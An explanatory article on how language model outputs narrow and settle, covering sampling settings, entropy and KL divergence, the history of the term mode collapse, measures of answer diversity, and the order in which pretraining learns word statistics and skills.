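# How the behaviour of large language models settles and narrows during training and sampling

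## What it means for a language model's behaviour to converge

Researchers and users use the word "convergence" for several different changes in the behaviour of large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An engineer who reports that a training run has converged means that more training no longer changes the model's predictions much. A novelist who complains that chatbots have converged usually means that they all produce the same story. These claims are independent, so one can be true when the other is false. Distinguishing the meanings requires a little probability and a basic understanding of how developers build these models.

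### How a model writes an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The German title of one Einstein paper has 12 words and comes to 27 tokens.) For every token $v$ in its vocabulary the network computes a score $z_v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

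$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/\tau)}$$

These probabilities are the model's output distribution for that context. A program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77, so it continues with "all the" about 34% of the time.

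The $\tau$ in the formula is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it, and higher values flatten it. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the program writes the same text every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0 as a common setting for code and mathematics, 0.7 for factual tasks and 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing.

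Most systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p sampling, the proposal of Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Either way the program rescales the survivors so that they again add up to one. Four candidate tokens, with scores from Jurafsky and Martin, are enough to show the effect:

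| Token | Score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.5, top-p 0.9 | τ = 0.5, min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps only two tokens because their probabilities, 0.59 and 0.32, add up to more than 0.9. Min-p also keeps "your", whose probability is just above the threshold of 0.059, a tenth of the top token's probability.

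Top-p and min-p differ more at high temperature. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce an example in which a model has to supply the last word of a sentence about rainbows, naming what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which falls to 34.4% at temperature 3. At that temperature, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight". Temperature alone is therefore a poor guide to how varied the answers will be, and a fair comparison of two models has to fix all the sampling settings.

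### Entropy and KL divergence

Min-p looks only at the top token, and *Top-H Decoding* (2025) objects that two distributions can share a top probability and still differ widely in the rest. Entropy takes in the whole distribution. It measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.21 for the τ = 1 column of the table and 0.93 for the τ = 0.5 column. For four outcomes, entropy ranges from zero, when one token is certain, to 1.39, when all four are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it is the effective number of outcomes. The τ = 1 column is as spread out as 3.4 equally likely tokens, and the τ = 0.5 column is as spread out as 2.5.

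KL divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on their order. It is 0.08 from the τ = 0.5 column to the τ = 1 column, and 0.11 in the other direction. If $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$, the divergence is infinite, as it is from a full distribution to its top-p version.

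Suppose "all" and "that" swap probabilities in the τ = 1 column. The entropy stays at 1.21 because the spread is the same, but the old and new distributions are 0.62 apart. A model's predictions can therefore change a lot during training without narrowing.

Both formulas treat every distinct string of tokens as a separate outcome, so two paraphrases of the same idea count as two outcomes. A model can therefore have high entropy and still make the same point every time, so researchers often group answers into kinds before applying the formulas, or use diversity scores that compare meanings.

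### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers show the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its computation) so that it gives more probability to the token that really comes next. The result is a base model. It can continue a text but often fails to follow an instruction. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps:

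- Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict such judgements, then train the language model to earn high scores from it, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.
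- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards answers that a program can verify, such as the result of a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests.

The goal of pretraining has a consequence for convergence. The loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If $P$ is the distribution of next tokens in the text and $Q$ the model's, the average loss splits in two:

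$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Training can shrink only the second term. A perfect model would reduce it to zero and have exactly the entropy of the text it learned from. So where human writers continue a sentence in many ways, pretraining pushes the model towards doing the same. By contrast, a reward for correct answers is equally high for a model that spreads its probability over ten correct solutions and for one that always gives the same solution, so the reward itself does not stop the model from losing the other nine.

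### Five senses of convergence

| Sense | Things to compare | Sign of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | One training run at two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | The KL divergence between their output distributions, averaged over many contexts, is close to zero |
| Agreement between runs | Models from one recipe with different seeds (the number that fixes random choices such as starting weights and data order) | Their output distributions are close to each other |
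| Concentration | One model's repeated answers to one prompt | A few kinds of answer take most of the probability |
| Homogeneity across models | Different models' answers to one prompt | The answers are more alike than a suitable baseline would predict |
| Attractor | Successive states of a process that feeds on its own output | From many starting points the process enters the same small set of states and stays there |

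A model's answers can still vary after pretraining. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from Olmo 3, a family of open models, at every stage of post-training. The base model had been trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text, yet its 16 responses to a story prompt amounted to 6.9 different stories on average, by a score that discounts responses with similar meanings. Two post-trained versions scored about 2.6.

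On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the figure after post-training was about 1.3, so sixteen answers amounted to little more than one distinct answer. Such low variety would be a problem for short stories, but it is hardly a defect here, because each problem has one right answer and users want that answer every time. The base model got 56% of the problems right at a single attempt and the version trained to reason step by step got 93%, so some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

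Concentration can also come from the sampler alone. At temperature zero any model gives sixteen identical answers, whatever its weights contain.

Agreement between models is also distinct from how concentrated each model's outputs are. Two models might each be asked to name a random integer from 0 to 100. If one always returns 97 and the other always returns 42, both are as concentrated as possible, but they never agree. If both spread their probability evenly over the 101 numbers, the KL divergence between them is zero, but their answers match only about once in a hundred tries. This holds whether the models come from rival companies or from training runs that differ only in their random seed.

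A process can be very likely to reach an attractor even when the probability of reaching it at any single step is low. Suppose a model repeatedly rewrites its own text, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of producing a sentence that all later rewrites leave unchanged. The probability that the process has reached that sentence after 500 steps is 99.3%.

### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

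Unwanted concentration is usually called mode collapse, a term that predates chat assistants and comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). Developers train these image generators as a contest between a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those pictures from real ones. A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one breed in a collection of dog photographs. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes mode collapse, also called "the Helvetica scenario", as the generator mapping many different random inputs to the same output. Complete collapse was rare in practice, but partial collapse was common. A partially collapsed generator might produce a batch of pictures of one dog from different angles.

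The tutorial classes all this as *non*-convergence. It reproduces a toy experiment in which the data form several clusters. The generator makes points from one cluster at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one. Training therefore never settles, even though the samples at any moment are concentrated in one cluster.

In November 2022, the writer janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, applied the term "mode collapse" to language models in the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post was about text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model replied in almost the same way every time that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the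 older untuned model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

Raising the temperature did not undo this. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before other sensible replies appeared. When janus altered words in the middle of a reply, the continuation usually fitted the change and then drifted back to the old ending. For this reason janus called these replies "attractors", a term that applies because the model generates each token from text it has already written.

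The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with "due to RLHF", which was wrong. Within two weeks janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reporting that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. According to a comment under the update, Jan Leike of OpenAI said those outputs came mostly from models that had already received further training. An RLHF model may therefore have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

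In March 2023 another forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes as a true RLHF model. The model no longer strongly favoured 97, and across several number prompts no type of model had consistently lower entropy than the others. Commenters also pointed out that the proper base for comparison was code-davinci-002, not davinci, as janus had already suspected.

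One commenter replied that next-token entropy could miss the phenomenon altogether, citing an anecdote in janus's post. OpenAI had accidentally pushed a model too far towards positive sentiment, and every story it started led to a wedding party. The events leading to the wedding could vary between samples, which would keep token entropy high even though the outcome was always the same. This objection is fair for stories but has less force for the random integers, where the whole answer is a single token and its entropy is the entropy of the answer. The 2022 account is still good evidence that one tuned model had sharply concentrated output distributions on some prompts, but results from that model don't show that RLHF in particular was the cause.

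The term "mode collapse" has since spread well beyond GANs. The gwern.net page *Generative AI mode collapse* applies it to the loss of "creativity" or "diversity" after RLHF or instruction-tuning, in pictures as well as prose. This looser use leaves out the target that GAN researchers had, which was for the generator to reproduce the variety of its training pictures. For an assistant, the exact meaning has to be that repeated answers to one prompt concentrate on fewer kinds of answer than a stated target or baseline has. (*Model* collapse is the loss of rare content when developers train successive models on earlier models' outputs.) For the random integer request, the target is an even spread over 101 numbers. "Are bugs real?" has no such built-in target, so anyone who calls the repeated reply a collapse has to name the baseline, such as the base model's answers under the same sampling settings.

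## How variety in a model's answers is measured

Researchers use several scores to compare the variety of a model's answers with that of a baseline, and these scores can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 uses a wider range of word sequences in stories than its base model does, but its stories are more similar to one another in meaning.

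### Kinds of answer

The simplest method is to sort the answers into kinds and compute the entropy of their shares. Suppose a model recommends a novel ten times and names *Middlemarch* eight times, *Emma* once and *Dracula* once. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.64. The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number, is about 1.9. A model that names two novels five times each has an effective number of 2, which is almost the same, although the first model has a dominant answer and the second does not.

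Several effective numbers together can separate these cases. Ecologists, who use effective numbers to count species, have a family of them, the Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of kind $i$, and the order $q$ controls how much weight the common kinds get. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula's value approaches the exponential of the entropy.

| Hill number | Split 8, 1, 1 | Split 5, 5 |
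|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (number of kinds) | 3 | 2 |
| Order 1 (exponential of entropy) | 1.89 | 2 |
| Order 2 (one over the chance that two random draws match) | 1.52 | 2 |
| Order ∞ (one over the largest share) | 1.25 | 2 |

The result also depends on how researchers sort the answers. The first set has three kinds of answer if they sort by title but only one if they sort by century, since all three novels are from the nineteenth. If they use software to sort, they have to choose how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and researchers who compare different companies' models disagree about that threshold.

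### Word sequences

Variety can also be measured by counting word sequences, without sorting the answers. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. The score is widely used and takes little computation, but Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that it penalises length. A longer text repeats more of its common words, so its score falls even when the underlying word frequencies are the same. A developer can therefore raise a model's score just by making its answers shorter. Psychologists met the same problem in the 1940s when they measured children's speech, where the ratio of different words to total words fell as a child talked more.

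The correction that Liu and colleagues proposed, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides by a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

$N$ is the number of different tokens, $C$ the total number of tokens and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different tokens expected in $C$ draws if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely.

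Liu and colleagues tested EAD on the replies of ten dialogue systems. Two systems had the same distinct score on everyday conversations, but EAD and human raters both ranked the one with longer replies higher. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation with the raters was 0.42 for the distinct score and 0.62 for EAD on these conversations. On film subtitles, the difference was smaller, at 0.62 for the distinct score and 0.65 for EAD. The sample of ten systems is small, and the researchers excluded raters who differed too much from the average.

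The EAD correction makes little difference for small sets of answers. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, 1,000 draws in which every token is equally likely would contain 984 different tokens on average, so EAD differs from the plain ratio by less than 2%. Real text repeats words far more than such draws would, so most of the length penalty remains when a researcher scores a handful of short answers.

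Neither score measures meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give an example in which someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording differs, but the replies all make the same point. Measures of sentence structure, such as those based on part-of-speech sequences that *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) describes, don't measure meaning either.

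### Meanings

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of answers $i$ and $j$, the mean pairwise distance of $K$ answers is the average of $1-\cos\theta_{ij}$ over all pairs:

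$$D = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

This score catches paraphrases, but it flattens out as variety grows. In a large sample of equally common and wholly unlike kinds, going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.875 to 0.938. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that would double both times. It starts from a table $\mathbf{K}$ of the similarities between all $n$ answers, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to one. They describe how the set spreads over independent directions, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

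$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. If answers are identical within a kind and completely different between kinds, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the kinds, so the ten novel recommendations again come to 1.89. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, so it can also distinguish a dominant answer from two rivals.

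With graded similarities the score is harder to read. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 give the matrix

$$\frac{\mathbf{K}}{2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.35\\ 0.35 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A Vendi score can be lower than the number of ideas a reader would count. Asked how a town could cut its traffic, a model might propose a congestion charge once and free buses the next time. The two proposals share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding model could easily put their similarity at 0.7. The similarity matrix, divided by the number of answers, then has eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, which give a Vendi score of about 1.53, although a reader would count two ideas. The 6.9 and roughly 2.6 different stories that Karouzos and colleagues report for Olmo 3 are Vendi scores, so they are best read as comparisons under one embedding model, not as counts of plots. Karouzos and colleagues also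 point out that their Vendi scores and mean distances come from the same table of similarities, so agreement between the two measures does not independently confirm either.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based scores on the same tests. They built datasets of 10,000 items and varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. No score responded to one property alone. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did well on artificial points, but its average correlation with the true order roughly halved on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the average correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for graph entropy, which is calculated on a network built from the embeddings. Some results changed with the embedding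 model. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, but their evidence comes from thousands of sentences on many topics, and the ranking might differ for sixteen answers to one prompt.

### Contradictions and correct answers

Two answers can be close in topic and still disagree. To detect this, *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses an inference classifier, a model that predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction counts +1, a neutral pair 0 and an entailment −1, and the score is the sum over all pairs. Karouzos and colleagues instead use the classifier's probabilities and average over pairs so that the number of answers matters less. On their scale, 0 means the answers all entail one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

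The traffic proposals would probably count as neutral, since a town can do both, so this score can also miss a real difference in ideas. A high score is not always good. On contested political questions, it may mean that the model presents several positions, or only that it is inconsistent. In arithmetic, contradictory answers mean that at least one is wrong.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers can measure variety among the correct answers separately. If a model solves a problem eight times by the same method and fails eight times in different ways, its answers look varied even though the correct ones are all alike. Karouzos and colleagues compute the mean pairwise distance for all answers and for the correct ones alone, and treat the difference as variety that came from errors. In Olmo 3, the share of the loss in variety that was still present among correct answers ranged from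 under 10% on one coding test to 83% on a test of following instructions. For programs, they also compare syntax trees, which show whether two working solutions have the same structure.

This method needs at least two correct answers per problem, so a weak model's average leaves out the problems it solves least often. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, cannot replace it, because sixteen copies of one correct solution give the same pass@16 as sixteen different correct solutions.

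### Temperature, sample size and length

A higher temperature makes any model's answers more varied, but some scores respond more than others. Tevet and Berant found that n-gram scores track temperature closely, and concluded that temperature mostly changes wording rather than content. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6. At 0.6, EAD was 18% lower on average, embedding distance 11% lower and the contradiction score only 3% lower. The run at 0.6 also used a top-p of 0.95 instead of 0.7, which lets the model choose from more tokens, so these figures probably understate the effect of temperature alone. On one set of news summaries, embedding distance was 10% higher at the lower temperature.

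The number of samples matters just as much. If a model spreads its choices evenly over the integers from 0 to 100, sixteen samples can include at most sixteen of them, and the effective number comes out far too low. The Vendi score also depends on sample size. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.7, the score is 1.5 for two answers, 3.9 for sixteen and 7.2 for a hundred, while the mean pairwise distance is 0.3 each time. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. This is a problem when the score is computed only on correct answers, because a better model has more of them.

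Answer length is harder to rule out. Karouzos and colleagues report that it does not explain their results, since tasks with similar answer lengths differed greatly in variety. Answers to school arithmetic problems and to a test of common misconceptions were both about 140 words long, but their mean distances were 0.13 and 0.26. However, these figures are averages over 13 models, so they do not cover the more important comparison, in which one model writes longer answers than another to the same prompt.

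### Agreement with people

Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write sets of replies that always varied in wording but had either high or low variety in content. Other workers then rated the sets. Their ratings clearly separated the high-variety sets from the low-variety ones. Scores based on neural networks separated them less well, and n-gram scores did not separate them clearly.

Human ratings of variety are also imperfect. In pilot tests, raters marked down varied sets if the writing was poor, and they struggled with sets of more than ten replies. Asking them to judge form and content separately did not work well. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had three people rate sets of five stories from each of three systems. The raters placed one system lower for variety than the automatic score did, possibly because its writing was weak. A reward model trained to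 recognise variety matched the raters' ranking better than cosine distance did, but with only three systems, this was a small test.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) replaces human raters with a language model, partly so that the quality of the answers does not affect the judgement of their variety. It also sets a useful minimum requirement, that a measure should not count scrambled word order or nonsense words as variety. Distinct-n fails this requirement because every new nonsense word raises the score.

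### Measuring against a target

None of these scores has a threshold that marks collapse. The Vendi score needs no reference data, which Friedman and Dieng present as an advantage. This makes the score easy to apply, but it also means the score can show only how spread out a set is, not whether it is too narrow.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, build the target into the definition. For a distribution $\pi$ over answers to one prompt, they take the expected similarity of two independent answers, on a scale $k$ from 0 to 1:

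$$C_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Y,Y'\sim\pi}\,[k(Y,Y')],\qquad R=\frac{C_k(q)}{C_k(p)}$$

Here $q$ is the model and $p$ is the target. If only identical answers count as similar, $C_k$ is the probability that two answers match. A ratio $R$ above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, meaning more variety than the target has. For the random integer prompt, the target probability of a match is 1/101, so a model that always returns 97 has an $R$ of 101.

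Skobelev and colleagues first took their targets from three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) in the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS). They gave four small instruction-tuned models a demographic profile and a survey question, and read off the probability of each answer option. They then compared the chance that two model answers match with how often two real respondents from the same group agreed. The median ratios before any further training were:

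| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After fine-tuning on the largest sets of real answers, all twelve medians lay between 0.99 and 1.02. About 3,000 examples were enough to bring them within 10% of 1. Smaller sets could move a median away from 1, and at one point the median for Qwen3.5 2B on the GSS rose from 0.99 to 2.22. For respondents held out of training and validation, the final medians were slightly higher, at 1.03 to 1.08. This is good evidence that a narrow model can learn the right spread if there is a sample of the target to train on, but no such sample exists for most of what people ask an assistant.

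A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 80% of a group says yes and a model says no 80% of the time, $R$ is exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability would have to move to make the model's distribution match the respondents'. Before fine-tuning, the median was at least 32% for every model and survey, so Qwen3.5 2B had about the right amount of variety, but often in the wrong answers. After fine-tuning, the medians were 6% to 11%.

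The second target was CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Two programs counted as more similar the fewer edits it took to turn one's syntax tree into the other's. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models were over-dispersed, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, while the Gemma models had ratios of 1.04 and 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1. The over-dispersion is less convincing than the survey results. Only 43% and 14% of the Qwen models' programs were valid Python, and the ratios cover only those. The human programs had all passed the judge's tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid, so some of the extra variety may have been mistakes. Also, under their default settings, only one of the two Qwen models reasoned before answering.

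A third experiment shows over-dispersion more cleanly, because the target was an artificial language with known probabilities. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks on samples of different sizes. The untrained networks spread their probability widely and had an average $R$ of about 0.24. With the smallest samples they were still over-dispersed after training, but with most larger ones they were too narrow. For exact matches, the expected ratio splits into three parts:

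$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p^{\top}b\right]$$

The variance is the variation between training runs, and $b$ is the difference between the average trained model and the target. The first two terms can only raise $R$. For example, if the target is a fair coin and half the runs learn 70% heads while the other half learn 30%, the average model matches the target, but each model has an $R$ of 1.16. Only the last term can be negative, as it is when a model still gives too little probability to the common outcomes. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 50%, $R$ is 0.61.

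As a model approaches its target the gap has to close, because

$$|C_k(p)-C_k(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

For a single token, a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1, and the bound then allows any gap. So even if a model predicts each next token very well, this bound does not guarantee that its whole answers are as varied as the target's.

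## How predictions settle during pretraining, and whether separate runs agree

A network starts pretraining with random weights, and its output distribution is close to uniform in every context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token gets a probability of about 0.002%. Training gradually turns this flat distribution into one that depends on the context.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". A model that has learned only how common each token is will predict commas, "the" and "of". Once it has learned which tokens tend to follow "the", it will predict words such as "first" and "same". With two tokens of context, "into the", it may predict "air" or "room", and it needs most of the sentence to predict "cup". Researchers call the frequencies behind the first three predictions unigram, bigram and trigram statistics, after the number of tokens involved.

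Using more context narrows the predictions, and this kind of narrowing removes errors. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, computed the entropy of such predictions for the Pile, a large collection of English text. It falls from 2.89 bits per byte of text for a predictor that uses only token frequencies to 2.04 for one that also uses the preceding token.

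### The usual sequence

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this process through 1,418 checkpoints. Their largest models came from Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They also used open copies of GPT-2 and trained 18 small models, with six seeds for each of three architectures. These were the transformer, which most current language models use, and Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

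Michaelov and colleagues tested models on words in ordinary sentences that appear in none of the training data. At each checkpoint, they compared the log-probability that the model gave each word with the log-probabilities calculated from counts of one-word to five-word sequences. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and then for longer sequences. As a model's predictions moved towards those based on longer sequences, they moved away from those based on shorter ones, and this shift was greater in larger models.

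A regression then tested how much three simple quantities explain together:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w\mid c)\approx a+b_1\log P_1(w)+b_5\log P_5(w\mid c)+b_s\,\mathrm{sim}(w,c)$$

$P_1$ is the frequency of the word $w$, $P_5$ is its probability given the four words before it, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine between the word's embedding and the average embedding of its context $c$. At first $b_1$ rose steeply while $b_5$ stayed at or slightly below zero. Then $b_1$ fell and $b_5$ rose, and finally both levelled off. Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later than the smaller.

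The regression fit best early in training, when word frequency has its greatest influence and a model is little more than a frequency table. At its best, it explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then dropped, most of all in the largest models, but after the earliest steps it never fell below 50%.

Even when a regression explains a high percentage of the variance, its predicted probabilities can still be far from the actual ones. For example, if a model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 across the test words, a regression that explains 98% of the variance has a typical error of 0.42, or a factor of about 1.5 in probability. A regression that explains 50% has a typical error of 2.1, or a factor of about 8.

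The behaviour that the regression misses also matters for usefulness, since the largest Pythia models pulled ahead on standard benchmarks during the last phase, while the fit was getting worse. The percentage concerns only the word that actually came next, so it doesn't measure how a model spreads the remaining probability. A good fit also doesn't prove that the network computes these three quantities, because any good predictor of English has to give common words and common phrases a high probability.

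Models also acquire skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. The tasks ranged from copying a word to translating it and then reversing its letters. For each pair of models, they compared the order in which the tasks reached 80% accuracy. The rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

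This agreement depends on a fixed threshold. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead used a relative threshold, set at a fraction of each model's own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach a relative threshold early without being able to do the task. With the fixed threshold, however, all the tasks that a model never learned tied for last place, so tasks that were too hard for every model probably raised the correlations.

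Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* that word forms settle before word meanings. They compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect endings, such as "I love books." and "I love book." Pythia models began to prefer the correct forms within the first 100 million tokens of training, and this preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. The models' internal vectors for the test words approached their final directions much later, after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Both figures are about a third of the full training run, so the timing may depend more on the planned length of training than on a fixed amount of text.

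### Why simple statistics might come first

The main theory is the distributional simplicity bias, which *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed for image classifiers. In this theory, a network first uses simple statistics of its data, such as averages, then relations between pairs of inputs, and later relations among three or more. Theorists already knew that simplified networks that compute only linear functions learn the most important directions of their task first if their starting weights are small.

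Belrose and colleagues give an argument for why this should happen. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ with average $\mu$, and the loss $L$ is a smooth function of it. A Taylor expansion of the average loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu)+\frac{L''(\mu)}{2!}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]+\frac{L'''(\mu)}{3!}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]+\dots$$

The first term depends only on the average of the data, the next on the variance, and the one after on the skew. In an untrained network the factorials keep the later terms small, so training gains most from improving the early ones. As the network fits the data, the later terms grow, roughly in order. Belrose and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proof, and it assumes that the higher derivatives of an untrained network are not unusually large.

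They did prove the step that connects the argument to text. A network can represent a token as a list of zeros with a single one in that token's place. The average of an entry is then the token's frequency. The average of the product of two entries, one for "New" and one for "York" in the next position, is the frequency of the pair "New York". Statistics of pairs of inputs are therefore bigram frequencies, statistics of triples are trigram frequencies, and so on. (Strictly, they include pairs with gaps between them, such as "the" and "dog" with any word in between, which the experiments left out.)

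The theory predicts that early in training, a model should do well on nonsense text that matches simple statistics of its training data, and that it should do worse on such text later. Belrose and colleagues generated this kind of text by drawing each token from the Pile's unigram or bigram frequencies, and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. As predicted, the low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text.

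The prediction did not include the later fall in loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss at late checkpoints was lower towards the end of each nonsense passage than near its beginning. This suggests that the model had become able to infer the passage's odd statistics from the passage itself. The only evidence that this ability explains the later fall is that it appears at about the step where the loss starts to fall again.

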